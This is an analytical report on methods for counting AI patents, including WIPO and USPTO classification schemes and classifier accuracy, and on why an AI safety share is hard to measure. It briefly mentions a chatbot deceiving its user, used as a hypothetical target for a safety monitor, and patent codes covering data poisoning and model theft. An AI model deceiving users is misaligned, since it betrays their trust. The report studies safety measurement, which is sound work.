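In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes artificial images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Many of today's image and video generators use diffusion models. Variational autoencoders learn the underlying structure of their training data and produce new examples from it. Autoregressive models generate a sequence step by step, as most language models do.

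Images and video were still the most common type of data in 2025, with over 13,800 families, but text had risen from about 3,400 families in 2023 to nearly 11,800. Software code had 1,616 families, almost five times the 2023 figure. A family can count under more than one type of model or data, and many patents describe a use without naming a type of model.

A single company can change these totals noticeably. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, has 2,985 generative AI patent families, nearly all published in 2025. They account for about 16% of that year's increase. OpenAI, by comparison, had only 35 patent filings worldwide by late 2025. A safety category would be much smaller than generative AI, so one company's filing campaign could easily determine the category's trend.

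### Where a safety invention would land

None of the WIPO or Japanese schemes has a heading for AI safety. The table shows where two hypothetical safety inventions would probably be classified. The first is a monitor that reads a language model's internal signals and stops the model when it is about to deceive its user. The second is a testing tool that sends a chatbot thousands of hostile prompts before release and records which ones produce harmful answers.

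| Scheme | Deception monitor | Hostile-prompt tester |
|---|---|---|
| WIPO, 2019 | Neural networks; natural language processing | Machine learning; dialogue |
| Japan Patent Office, 2024 | AI core code or keywords | Keywords, perhaps also the AI core code |
| WIPO, 2024 | Large language models; text; software/other | Large language models; text or software code; software/other |
| WIPO, 2026 | Large language models; text | Large language models; text or software code |

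In each case, the inventions would be grouped with patents for making chatbots faster or more fluent. The 2024 category "software/other" is especially uninformative. It contains roughly 29,000 of the patent families published from 2014 to 2023, far more than any other application, because WIPO uses it for patents that do not mention a particular industry.

The "Security" heading mostly covers the use of AI to protect other things, although its name suggests AI safety. In the 2019 scheme it includes spam filters, surveillance cameras, cryptography and face recognition. The 2024 report's example is an IBM patent for a method that uses a generative adversarial network to verify a transmitter's identity. None of these inventions makes an AI system itself more controllable or reliable.

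Some safety inventions would still end up in the Security category. The 2024 search assigns a patent to Security if the word "security" appears anywhere in its title, abstract or claims. The hostile-prompt tester would qualify if its inventor described it as a security test, and it would be one of the 2,226 Security families from 2014 to 2023. If the inventor wrote only about harmful answers, it would probably stay in software/other. A count of Security patents would therefore include many irrelevant inventions and still miss much safety work. The 2026 update does not break patents down by application, so it has no Security figure.

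Other headings are similarly misleading. "Control methods" covers AI that controls machinery, such as a factory process or a vehicle, rather than people's control over AI. "Adversarial learning" could include defenses against hostile inputs, but also methods for generating more realistic images. "Privacy/anonymity" would include some inventions relevant to safety in the broad sense, such as a way to keep personal data out of a model's answers, but also inventions for making anonymous telephone calls.

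WIPO's 2024 report has a chapter on concerns about generative AI, which discusses deepfakes, bias and false answers and recommends human oversight and resistance to attacks. But WIPO did not separately count patents that address these problems. Its 97 search descriptions include tattoo generation and meme creation, but not safety, alignment or misuse. The closest are "AI understanding", fact-checking and cybersecurity. Safety patents could still have entered the collection through broader descriptions, but WIPO's categories give no way to separate them from the rest.

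### Open searches and aging vocabulary

The main advantage of codes and keywords is that other people can rerun the search and see why it selected a particular patent. They can also find mistakes, which is impossible with the EPO's unpublished Y02 searches. In WIPO's 2024 search for diffusion models, for example, "probabilistic" appears as "probalistic", so parts of the search as printed would find almost nothing. A reader could correct the spelling and measure the difference.

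WIPO has given up some of this advantage. Its 2024 searches use EconSight's own technology labels as well as public codes, and the final selection depends on a trained model, so the search terms, which outsiders can read, are not enough to reproduce the count. The 2026 update uses the same method and reports no new test of its accuracy, although the patents it adds come from a period when the technology and its vocabulary were changing quickly.

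The terms applicants use can greatly affect how many patents WIPO counts in a category. Large language models are autoregressive, so the categories for large language models and autoregressive models should overlap heavily. Yet from 2023 to 2025, patents on large language models increased sixteenfold, while those on autoregressive models increased only about fourfold. WIPO's explanation is that applicants now tend to write "large language model" where they might once have written "autoregressive model". A search for only the older term would have missed most of the growth.

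Changes in technology can have the same effect. Patents on speech, voice and music fell in 2024, even though companies were developing voice products. WIPO suggests that many newer voice systems are built on general language models, so their patents may now appear under text.

Codes also go out of date. WIPO's index lists G06F 17/27 and 17/28 for natural language processing, but the Japan Patent Office notes that this subject has since moved to G06F 40 in its own classification, and WIPO's 2024 searches use the new code as well. The index's general AI search includes neither G06F 40 nor the phrase "language model". If the inventor of the deception monitor wrote only about a "large language model" and the examiner assigned only G06F 40, the search would miss the monitor, leaving it out of both the number of safety patents and the AI total used to calculate their share.

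## Finding AI patents with a trained classifier: the USPTO approach

A search by codes and keywords can find only documents that match its designers' lists. Economists at the USPTO instead trained neural networks on examples of patents that almost certainly concern AI and patents that almost certainly don't, then used the networks to estimate the probability that each remaining US patent document concerns AI.

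Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020) built the first version of the Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for *Inventing AI*, a study of how AI has spread through US patents. The USPTO released the dataset in 2021, and Emer and colleagues later combined it with the climate tags. The current version, which Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) describe in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, covers 15.4 million patents and pre-grant publications from 1976 through 2023.

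### Eight kinds of AI

The AIPD divides AI into eight component technologies. The last column shows the share of 11.7 million documents that received each label in the 2020 version.

| Component | What it covers | Share labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and control | Making and carrying out plans to reach a goal | 6.6% |
| Knowledge processing | Representing facts and deriving new ones | 6.0% |
| AI hardware | Physical equipment designed to run AI software | 3.4% |
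| Vision | Extracting information from images and video | 2.7% |
| Machine learning | Methods that learn from data | 1.3% |
| Natural language processing | Understanding and using human language | 1.1% |
| Speech | Recognizing words in sound | 0.6% |
| Evolutionary computation | Methods that imitate evolution, such as genetic algorithms | 0.3% |

A document counts as AI if it has at least one label, and 10.8% of the documents did. The definition is deliberately broad. A document qualifies if its abstract or claims describe the use of any AI component, even if the AI is not the new part of the invention. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, give a patent on a fuzzy-logic controller for cooling a computer chip as an example of planning and control. Researchers who want a narrower definition can use only some of the labels, such as machine learning.

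### From sure examples to a probability

The USPTO team adapted a method that Aaron Abood and Dave Feltenberger published in 2018. It starts with a seed set, a small group of patents that very probably belong to the category. The team selected patents with matching codes in several classification systems. For example, a patent entered the speech seed set only if it had a speech code in the CPC, the IPC, the older US classification and the Derwent index, a commercial database with its own codes. Four of the eight components use all four systems, and most of the others use three. The seed sets in the original version ranged from 82 documents for evolutionary computation to 2,659 for AI hardware.

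The team also needed an anti-seed set of patents that very probably do not belong. A random selection from all patents would have included some AI, so they first excluded documents related to the seeds. For machine learning, they began with 959 seeds and added their patent families, every document that cites them or that they cite, and the families of those documents. They also added all documents with a CPC code at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among US patent documents in general. These steps added 61,079 documents, and following citations and families one step further added another 470,598. The team then drew 15,000 anti-seeds at random from the remaining 11.2 million documents.

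Patent examiners later read a sample of 216 seeds and 216 anti-seeds. Seventeen of the seeds did not concern AI and 16 of the anti-seeds did, so about 92% of the sample was labeled correctly.

The team trained a separate neural network for each of the eight components. Each network converts every word in a document's abstract and claims into a list of 300 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. It processes this text one word at a time, while another part of the network handles citations to and from the document. It then combines the results into an estimated probability that the document belongs to the component. A document counts as AI if any of the eight probabilities is at least 50%, so a mistake by one network can misclassify it.

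### How accurate the original labels were

Seeds and anti-seeds make an easy test because the method leaves out the unclear documents in between. For a harder test, Toole and colleagues drew 368 documents at random from outside the training examples. Two examiners with experience in AI read each document, and another examiner settled any disagreement. The examiners found that 40 of the documents concerned AI.

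The networks labeled 37 documents as AI, but only 15 of these were among the 40 that examiners had labeled as AI, for a precision of 40.5% and a recall of 37.5%. A recreated version of WIPO's 2019 search found only four of the 40.

Two other figures from this test give too favorable an impression. The networks classified 87% of the documents correctly, but a program that labeled nothing as AI would have been right for 89%. The networks also labeled 37 documents as AI, close to the true total of 40, because 22 wrong inclusions nearly canceled out 25 omissions. A dataset like this can estimate the number of AI patents well but still identify individual ones poorly. Because the sample contained only 40 AI documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

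### What changed in the 2023 update

The original networks gave a word the same numbers wherever it appeared, so they treated "transformer" identically in a patent on power lines and one on language models. The update uses BERT for Patents, a language model trained on 100 million patents and related documents, which takes the surrounding words into account. The update no longer uses citations. The patents in the training data cite 760,564 different US patents, and the old design could handle only 50,000.

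The update also adds training examples from near the decision boundary, where it is hard to tell whether a patent concerns AI. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (Erana and Finlayson, 2024) describes how these were collected through active learning, in which a program selects the examples that people label. A simple classifier selected the patents whose classification was least certain, and students with experience in AI research labeled them. After every ten labels, the program retrained the classifier and selected more patents. The students labeled 1,149 patents in about 50 hours.

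Erana and Finlayson used some of these patents to test several classifiers. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The USPTO's original design scored 0.82 on easy patents, which came from the seeds and anti-seeds, but only 0.62 on patents near the boundary. Their own best design scored 0.91 on the easy patents and 0.69 on those near the boundary. Better training examples and a better language model helped, but boundary cases remained much harder to classify.

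Pairolero and colleagues gave the boundary cases extra weight in training because there were few of them. In speech, for example, only 19 boundary documents were positive examples, and each counted as much as 788 anti-seeds. The team also added seeds from 2019 to 2023 and documents that examiners had labeled for the original evaluation. After training on the examiner-labeled documents, the team could no longer use them as an independent test.

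### Where the two versions disagree

The original and the update often flag different documents. At least one version flagged 376,870 documents from 1976 to 2020 for machine learning, and the versions disagreed about 70.21% of them. For AI as a whole, the disagreement rate was 54.99%. In about 42% of the machine learning disagreements, one version gave a probability of at least 90% and the other gave 10% or less.

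To see which version was right more often, the team took 1,000 documents from 2019 and reviewed 229 disagreements between the versions about individual components. The update had the higher F1 score for seven of the eight components. But the study's headline figures come from just 30 documents, on which the versions disagreed about whether they were AI.

| 30 disagreements about "any AI" | 2023 update | Original |
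|---|---|---|
| AI documents labeled as AI | 15 | 4 |
| Other documents wrongly labeled as AI | 7 | 4 |
| AI documents missed | 4 | 15 |
| Other documents correctly left out | 4 | 7 |
| Precision | 68.18% | 50% |
| Recall | 78.95% | 21.05% |

The two versions gave opposite results for every document in the table, so exactly one was right each time and their recall figures add up to 100%. The update was right for 19 documents and the original for 11.

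These figures describe only hard cases in the dataset. Including the clear AI patents that both versions find would raise the update's precision and recall, while including the AI patents that both miss would lower its recall. The choice of year probably also favored the update, since 90% of its boundary examples came from 2018. The researchers regard the improvement as an upper bound.

The update's precision of 68.18% comes from the 22 documents in the table that only the update labeled as AI. In a larger review, three different reviewers read another 300 randomly chosen documents that only the update had labeled as AI, and judged that 38.67% concerned AI. If that percentage holds for all 1.1 million such documents from 1976 to 2020, about 680,000 of the update's additions are wrong.

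The three reviewers also seem to have had different ideas of what AI is. Each read 100 of the documents, and the share they accepted ranged from 20% to 59%. Pairolero and colleagues explain that many patents describe a system that receives data and processes it to produce a result. It's hard to say when such a system becomes AI, especially in planning and control, where a device might simply respond to a sensor signal.

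### Choosing a threshold

At a 50% threshold, the update labels about 50% more documents as AI each year than the original does. This affects the answer to the government's question about safety. If safety patents made up 3% of AI patents under the original labels, the same patents would make up 2% under the new ones.

The dataset includes the probabilities, so researchers can choose a different threshold. A higher threshold wrongly includes fewer patents but misses more AI patents. A researcher counting AI patents would want precision and recall to be equal, so that wrong inclusions and omissions cancel out. Someone studying how far AI has spread into other industries might accept more wrong inclusions to miss fewer AI patents.

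In the original version, precision and recall were equal at a threshold of about 35%. Pairolero and colleagues could not measure this for the update because they had used the test documents for training. Instead, they looked for thresholds at which the update identifies about as many AI documents as the original.

| Threshold in the update | What its total matches |
|---|---|
| 81% | The original at 35%, for 2000–2014 |
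| 90% | The original at 35%, from 2017 on |
| 86% | A compromise between 81% and 90% |
| 93% | The original at 50% |

None of these thresholds makes the two versions select the same documents. The first three also depend on the original test, which included only 40 AI documents. If the original's trend is right, a researcher who uses 86% for every year will count too few AI patents before 2015 and too many after 2016, so AI patenting will appear to grow faster than it did.

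### Two components that did worse

Evolutionary computation had too few examples. Even after the update, its seed set had 101 documents, while the others had between 725 and 2,885. Examiners had agreed on only two more positive examples. The network's F1 score was 0.306 on its training data, and the two versions disagreed on 95.35% of the documents that either one flagged.

AI hardware was the only component in which the update did worse than the original. Its F1 score on the training data was 0.832, but on the reviewed disagreements the update had a precision of 27.78% and a recall of 41.67%, compared with 58.33% on both measures for the original. A shortage of examples does not explain these problems, because AI hardware had the largest seed set.

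Pairolero and colleagues suggest that the people who labeled the training documents may have disagreed about what counts as AI hardware. Patents on AI software often describe the computer that runs it, and some equipment has many uses. A quantum computer, for example, might speed up both AI training and codebreaking. The seed set may have added to the confusion, because some documents needed only one CPC code to be included, and one of the accepted codes was G06N 3/02, which covers neural networks in general.

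Labelers also disagree about whether a document counts as AI at all. Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. The students who labeled boundary cases had a high kappa of 0.806. The USPTO's examiners disagreed on 84 of the 368 documents in the original test, which gives a kappa of only about 0.28. The students all worked in one laboratory, so they may have shared an idea of AI that other experts would not accept.

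### Extending the labels to China and to recent years

The AIPD covers only US documents, but other researchers can use its training examples to label patents elsewhere. Fang and colleagues used the seeds and anti-seeds to train a newer language model, PatentSBERTa, on the eight components, then applied it to US patents and to Chinese patents with English abstracts and claims. They dropped evolutionary computation because it again had too few examples.

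Their classifier identified 651,630 Chinese AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023. In 2023, China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States 48,197, about a fifth of all patents granted in each country. The researchers checked the Chinese labels using citations and vocabulary. Chinese patents labeled as AI cited US AI patents more intensively than other Chinese patents did, and their wording was closer to that of US AI patents.

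Fang and colleagues report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%, and present this as a large improvement on the USPTO's 40.5% and 37.5%. The comparison is unfair to the USPTO because the tests used different kinds of documents. Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on seeds and anti-seeds held back from training, while the USPTO's examiners read random documents from outside both sets. The new classifier may well be better, but these figures don't show by how much.

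The official labels are also becoming dated. The catalog entry for USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, updated in July 2026, still lists 2023 as the last year covered. The office's general patent data extends to the end of 2025, according to USPTO's *PatentsView releases Q4 2025 data update* (2026). The AIPD therefore has no labels for 2024 and 2025, when generative AI patenting was growing rapidly.

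### A ninth component for safety

None of the eight components concerns safety. The deception monitor and the hostile-prompt tester from the WIPO comparison would probably fall under machine learning or natural language processing. The AIPD could help count AI patents as a whole, but it can't show which are about safety.

A ninth network could in principle learn to recognize safety inventions, but it would need a seed set. The USPTO could build its seed sets automatically because classification systems already had codes for speech, vision and the other components. No code exists for AI safety, so people would have to read patents to choose the seeds.

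Training a classifier might not require many labelled patents. Erana and Finlayson trained their best design on only 24, split evenly between AI and other inventions and between easy and hard cases, and it reached an F1 score of 0.75. However, half of the patents in their test concerned AI, and precision would probably be much lower for a category as rare as safety. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to subjects narrower than AI.

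The usual anti-seeds would be little help either. They come from documents far from the seeds in codes, citations and families, so most would have nothing to do with AI. A network could learn to separate patents on detecting deception in AI from patents on door hinges just by recognizing AI, without learning anything about safety. It would also need negative examples closer to the seeds, such as a patent that examines a language model's internal signals to make the model faster. Active learning could help find these, but people would still have to agree on how to label them.

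The AIPD's networks also leave out the description, where inventors usually state their aims. In Erana and Finlayson's tests, adding the beginning of the description did not improve the identification of AI patents. But the description could matter much more for identifying safety patents, because a safety invention and a capability invention may use the same technique and differ only in their stated purpose.

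## How far the methods agree on what an AI patent is

A government that wants to express safety patents as a share of AI patents has to choose a method for finding the AI patents. The choice would hardly matter if the methods all selected roughly the same documents. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do by applying four methods to all the patents the USPTO granted from 1990 to 2019.

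### Four counts of the same patents

One method is WIPO's search by codes and keywords, and another is the USPTO's trained classifier. For the classifier, the researchers used the original AIPD, from August 2021, and left out pre-grant publications. A third method is a plain keyword search for more than 40 terms, such as "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition". The economist Iain Cockburn and colleagues compiled the terms in 2018, and the researchers looked for them anywhere in a patent, including the description.

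The remaining method counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one AI research paper. It can work only for patents that cite research, which made up about a third of US patents in 2019.

| Method | AI patents found | Share that all four methods found |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 18.6% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 6.3% |
| Citations to science | 178,004 | 5.7% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 1.7% |
| At least one of the four | about 732,000 | 1.37% |

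An appendix to the study gives the keyword total as 67,187, but the main results use 54,145. AI made up from 3% to 17% of US patents in 2019, depending on the method.

All four methods agreed on only 10,062 patents, or 1.37% of the total. This somewhat overstates their disagreement, because the keyword set contains only 7.4% of the total, and the four methods could not have agreed on more than that.

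Differences in size don't fully explain the low overlap. The WIPO and citation sets are almost equally large, so they could have been nearly identical. Hötte and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of patents in both sets by the number in at least one. No pair of methods scored above about 20% in any year. At 20%, the WIPO and citation sets would share about 56,000 patents, roughly a third of each.

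The USPTO set is the largest, but it leaves out about 137,000 patents that at least one other method selected. Based on the totals, at least two-thirds of the 732,000 patents must be in only one set.

### Why the sets differ

The methods differ partly because some cover only AI techniques, while others also cover inventions that merely use them. The keyword list does not include fuzzy logic, for example, so a keyword search would find the AIPD's fuzzy-logic chip cooler only if its text contained another term on the list.

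The methods also differ in how they classify machines. Because "robot" is a keyword, 31% of the keyword patents fall in the CPC section for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4% of the USPTO set. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, is among the ten largest owners of keyword patents but is not in the top ten under any other method. A robot arm that repeats one fixed movement can count as AI under the keyword method, but it would not fit the USPTO's definition of AI hardware.

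Chemistry patents make up 16% of the citation method's set, compared with 1% to 3% of the other sets. Many of these are biotechnology patents, which often come from university research. WIPO's set is the most uniform. About 95% of it belongs to the CPC's physics section, which includes computing, because WIPO's search filters for codes from that section.

D'Alessandro (2025), in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies*, trains two classifiers instead of using a single definition. One identifies software that learns or reasons, and the other identifies robots and autonomous vehicles. Outside the training examples, the first selected about 386,000 patent applications and the second about 354,000, with some in both. The total can therefore change a great deal depending on whether a researcher counts robotics as AI.

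The choice can also change what a study finds. In *Artificial intelligence and radical innovation*, Grashof and Kopka (2022) divided the AI patents of European companies into techniques, such as learning methods, and applications, such as robots that sense and react. They counted an invention as radical if its patent combined technical fields that no earlier patent in their data had combined. Companies with more knowledge of AI applications were more likely to produce radical inventions, and companies with more knowledge of AI techniques were less likely to. For small and medium-sized companies, however, knowledge of techniques was an advantage. Treating all AI patents as one group would have mixed these opposite effects.

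### Mistakes as well as definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from classification errors. If the original AIPD's precision of 40.5% held for the 595,047 patents here, about 354,000 would not concern AI even under the USPTO's broad definition. That is more than twice the size of WIPO's set. The estimate is rough because the precision comes from a small test.

Researchers disagree about which mistakes the simpler methods make. Pairolero and colleagues describe the WIPO and Cockburn approaches as precise but likely to miss a lot. D'Alessandro warns that keyword searches include too much because they ignore context, and that classification codes miss new kinds of invention. Both views can be right, because the results of a keyword search depend on which part of the patent is searched. Cockburn's team searched only titles, where a mention of neural networks probably means that the patent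 is about them. Hötte and colleagues searched the full text, where "decision making", another of the keywords, might appear in a patent on almost anything.

Recall also depends on the definition. WIPO's search appears poor when the test counts every invention that uses AI, but it might do much better at finding inventions in AI itself. The definition also affects comparisons with the Georgetown database behind Thomas and Murdick's primer, which relies on codes and keywords. Pairolero and colleagues note that the database contains just over 10,000 patents and about 65,000 applications worldwide for 2020. With a threshold of 35%, the original AIPD has nearly 150,000 documents for that year from the United States alone.

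Better classifiers should reduce the errors. In *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, Wu, Min and colleagues found substantial weaknesses in the widely used methods and trained new models on more reliably labeled examples. Their models outperformed the USPTO's, and they plan to keep updating the resulting dataset, AIPat. But even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to decide whether a milking machine with a neural network is an AI invention.

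### Diverging trends

The methods also disagree about when AI patenting grew fastest. The table shows how much the yearly number of patents increased over each decade.

| Method | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 98% | 39% | 377% |
| WIPO | 238% | 121% | 302% |
| Citations to science | 669% | 132% | 91% |
| USPTO | 387% | 116% | 107% |

Under the keyword and WIPO methods, AI patenting took off in the 2010s, but under the other two it grew more slowly than in either earlier decade. An economist using the citation data might therefore look for the cause of a slowdown, such as AI research narrowing to fewer topics, while one using the keyword data would try to explain a boom.

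Some evidence favors the boom over the slowdown. D'Alessandro, who counts patent families rather than US grants, also finds a sharp acceleration after 2012, when deep learning began to produce much better results. The USPTO's slowdown may partly reflect its older classifier. Pairolero and colleagues show that the yearly count was fairly flat from 2015 to 2018 in the original AIPD but rose slightly in the updated version. But the keyword method could exaggerate growth if inventors simply began to use fashionable terms such as "machine learning" more often, as Hötte and colleagues acknowledge.

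### Where the methods agree

Some findings hold under all four methods. Companies own 85% to 91% of the patents, and applicants from the United States account for 62% to 75%, although they are naturally overrepresented in US data. IBM is the largest owner in every set, and Microsoft and Google are always in the top five. Patents in many technical fields also cite AI patents, which is one sign of a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing.

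Hötte and colleagues describe AI patents as concentrated among a few firms, but the four largest owners hold only 12% to 18% of the company-owned patents, and their lead is mostly in computing and electronic communication. They found no consistent rise in concentration over the three decades they studied. Patents also cannot show who controls the data and computing power needed to train large models.

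The methods disagree on more detailed questions. Samsung is among the five largest owners of AI patents under three methods but is not in the top ten under the citation method. For 2010 to 2017, 22% of AI patents in the USPTO set had public research support, compared with 52% in the citation set, so a government's estimate of how much its research funding contributes to AI invention could depend heavily on the method used.

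### The effect on a safety share

If 2,000 of the US patents from 1990 to 2019 concerned AI safety, and every method included all of them among its AI patents, the safety share would still depend heavily on the method, because the methods count such different numbers of AI patents. The trend in that share would also depend on the method. The last column of the table assumes that the yearly number of safety patents doubled between 2010 and 2019.

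| Method | Safety share, 1990–2019 | Change in the yearly safety share, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 3.7% | Falls by 58% |
| WIPO | 1.3% | Falls by 50% |
| Citations to science | 1.1% | Rises by 5% |
| USPTO | 0.34% | Falls by 3% |

With the same safety patents, one official could report that safety is losing ground quickly and another that it is keeping pace.

In practice, the numerator would also vary. The keyword list includes "natural language processing" but not "language model" or "chatbot", so it could easily miss a tool that tests chatbots with hostile prompts. If the keyword set contained only half of the 2,000 safety patents, its safety share would be 1.8% instead of 3.7%. From that percentage alone, a reader couldn't tell whether safety work was rare or the search had missed it.

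### Whether using several methods helps

Hötte and colleagues advise researchers to use several methods before drawing conclusions, and to choose methods that suit the question. They recommend the keyword or WIPO method for studying AI as a general-purpose technology, the USPTO method for studying how widely AI has spread, and citations for studying the links between research and invention. They recommend no method for studying safety, which their study did not cover.

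The advice works well for a finding such as IBM's lead, which is large enough to hold under any of the definitions. A safety category would be much smaller than the disagreement between the methods. About 722,000 patents are in at least one set but not in all four, which is 361 times the hypothetical 2,000 safety patents.

One way to combine the methods is to keep only the patents on which all four agree. If safety patents were spread through the sets like other AI patents, 27 of the 2,000 would remain. Searching all 732,000 patents that any method selected would lose fewer safety patents but make them harder to pick out. Suppose a safety search finds 75% of the safety patents and wrongly selects 2% of the others. In the combined set, it would return 1,500 correct results and about 14,600 wrong ones, a precision of 9%. In the keyword set, the same search would have a precision of 59%, but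 only if that set contained all the safety patents.

Using several methods is more useful for checking a trend. On the figures for 2010 to 2019, safety patents' share of AI patents would have risen under all four methods if the yearly number of safety patents had grown by more than 377%, and fallen under all four if it had grown by less than 91%. Between those rates, the direction would depend on the method. The growth in safety patents would therefore show whether the choice of method mattered, but none of the four methods can measure it.

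A researcher could avoid some of the problem by searching the whole patent collection for safety patents, without first filtering for AI, and publishing the count alongside any percentage. The denominator should be about as broad as the definition of safety. If safety means controlling advanced AI, a suitable denominator would be patents on AI techniques, since including many robot arms and engine controllers would only make the share look smaller. If safety includes driver-assistance systems and lending models, the denominator should also include the many inventions that merely use AI.

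## Searching for safety-relevant AI patents by code and keyword

A researcher searching directly for safety patents has to rely on the codes examiners assign and the words inventors use. The closest code to a safety category is G06N 5/045, for AI that explains its reasoning, which WIPO added to the IPC in January 2023. The G06N codes below follow the January 2025 IPC and the January 2026 CPC definitions. According to WIPO's *International Patent Classification* news page, the 2027 revision has been available since July 2026, so anyone repeating the search should check it for changes.

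### The code for explainable AI

The WIPO title for G06N 5/045 lists explanation of inference, explainable AI and interpretable AI. Inference here means the steps a system takes from data to a conclusion. Under the USPTO definitions, the code covers a model that explains, or helps explain, its reasoning to the user "in the context of diagnostic or decision support." A program that advises a bank to reject a loan and lists its reasons would qualify.

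A general revision of the AI section introduced the code for explainable AI. WIPO (2023) explains that the IPC's member offices look for areas with many applications, rapid growth and codes too coarse for an effective search. Explainable AI evidently met these criteria, but a technology that produces few patents might not, even if it matters a great deal to governments.

The CPC had the same code earlier, under a different title. USPTO's *G06N Computer Systems Based on Specific Computational Models*, an early version of the definitions, titles it "explanation of inference steps." That title suits expert systems, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists and can show which rules led to a conclusion. The definition's related words included "fault," "abnormal" and "alarm," so examiners probably also used the code for equipment that reports why a machine has broken down.

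The CPC adopted the IPC's changes in January 2023, according to an announcement on the Cooperative Patent Classification (2022) website. The title changed much more than the definition, which still requires diagnostic or decision support and lists faults and alarms. A chart of patents under this code would therefore mix two generations of technology. A rise after 2023 could mean that inventors were working more on explanation, or only that examiners used the code more often once a popular subject appeared in its title. Offices that use only the IPC had no such code before 2023, and their older patents have it only if someone reclassified them.

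The code also leaves out much of the work on explaining neural networks. It belongs to a branch for symbolic inference, meaning reasoning with explicit facts and rules, and a language model has no list of rules to display. Some methods for explaining neural networks fall under other codes. G06N 3/042 includes rule-based models that explain or control a neural network, and G06N 3/045 includes neural networks that explain or control other networks. The equivalent codes in the early definitions mentioned control but not explanation, so the offices seem to have noticed the new research and made room for it in several codes at once.

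G06N 3/045 is also the code for transformers. If the deception monitor from the earlier comparison used a second neural network to watch a chatbot, it could get the same code as the chatbot's design. It would fit G06N 5/045 poorly, because it stops a model instead of explaining a decision to someone. The hostile-prompt tester would not fit G06N 5/045 either, because it explains nothing.

### Other candidate codes

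Several other codes include safety inventions, but each also includes a good deal of unrelated work.

| Code | Safety inventions it could include | What else it includes |
|---|---|---|
| G06N 3/094, adversarial learning | Defenses against deceptive inputs and poisoned training data | The attacks themselves |
| G06N 3/091, active learning | Training that relies on human judgment | Cheaper ways to label data |
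| G06N 3/092, reinforcement learning | Rewards that reflect what people want | Most other learning by trial and error |
| G06N 3/098, distributed learning | Training that leaves personal data on users' devices | Splitting a large training job among many computers |
| G06F 21/00, computer security | Protection of a model against theft or tampering | Passwords, copy protection and other computer security |

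Adversarial learning is the most promising of these. The code covers inputs designed to fool a model, methods for detecting such inputs, and training that makes a model more resistant to them. It also covers data poisoning and model theft. Methods for stealing a model and for preventing the theft can therefore get the same code. This helps examiners, who need to compare a defense with the attacks it is meant to stop, but a researcher who wants only the defenses has to read the patents. The definition also lists Wasserstein losses, a technique for training image generators, so some patents under the code probably have nothing to do with attacks.

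Training from human feedback has two possible codes. G06N 3/091 generally covers training with people in the loop, but its definition gives the usual aims as reducing the cost of labeling or improving accuracy. The definition of G06N 3/092 lists reward functions and PPO, an algorithm that developers have often used to train chatbots on human preferences. Neither definition distinguishes teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests from teaching it to write better poems.

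In federated learning, many phones or hospitals train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. Privacy is a common reason for doing this, but the definition of G06N 3/098 doesn't mention it. The code covers any network whose training can run on several machines, so it also includes methods for training very large models faster.

The title of the computer security code, as listed in Patent Classification Explorer's *G06F 21/00*, refers to protection "against unauthorised activity." That wording fits a defense against someone copying a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). It fits less well when the model itself causes the problem. For example, a chatbot can deceive its user while running exactly as its owner installed it, without any break-in.

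Robot and vehicle inventions that merely use a neural network go under their field of application, such as B25J 9/00 for programmable robot arms or G05B 19/00 for the control of industrial robots. An arm that slows down when a person comes close may get the same code whether it uses AI or a simple light sensor, so a researcher would have to combine these codes with an AI label, as Emer and colleagues did with the climate tags.

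The word "safety" does not appear in the definitions for G06N. "Alignment" appears once, in "feedback alignment," which is a way to calculate adjustments to a neural network during training and has nothing to do with human goals.

### Words with too many meanings

Most AI safety terms are also ordinary engineering words. A search for "safety" finds seat belts, factory guards and medicine caps. "Alignment" finds methods for lining up photographs, gene sequences or the layers of a computer chip. "Bias" finds bias voltages in electronics, and "transparent" finds glass. Almost any inventor might call a product "robust." Limiting the search to AI patents removes results such as medicine caps, but many other irrelevant results remain.

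Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) measured this difficulty in research papers in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*. They took 13 terms from the AI risk guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dropped "valid" and "accurate," which matched too much AI research to be useful, and added "trust." They then searched the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021. About 14% of the papers, or 322,209, contained at least one term, and from 2016 on their number grew faster than AI research as a whole.

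Readers could easily conclude from these figures that a seventh of AI research concerns trustworthiness. To check, the researchers looked at the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term.

| Term | How the 50 papers used it |
|---|---|
| Reliability | More than half in NIST's sense; about a third used AI to make something else more reliable |
| Safety | About half in NIST's sense; the rest used AI to make another activity safer |
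| Security | About half applied AI to security problems; another eight mentioned security only in passing |
| Bias | Nearly two-thirds in a technical sense; about a third concerned discrimination |
| Explainability | Mostly in the sense of explainable AI |

Irrelevant results include a system that checks whether workers are wearing safety helmets and a crop-monitoring method that mentions food security as a motivation. The study is inconsistent about bias, since its summary describes researchers as evenly split between the two meanings. The most cited papers may also differ from the rest.

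Even the correct results are mostly about safety in the broad sense. NIST considers an AI system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, a definition that covers a driverless car that avoids pedestrians. About a third of the 50 safety papers concerned autonomous vehicles. Even after removing every false result, a researcher would have few papers on keeping advanced AI under human control.

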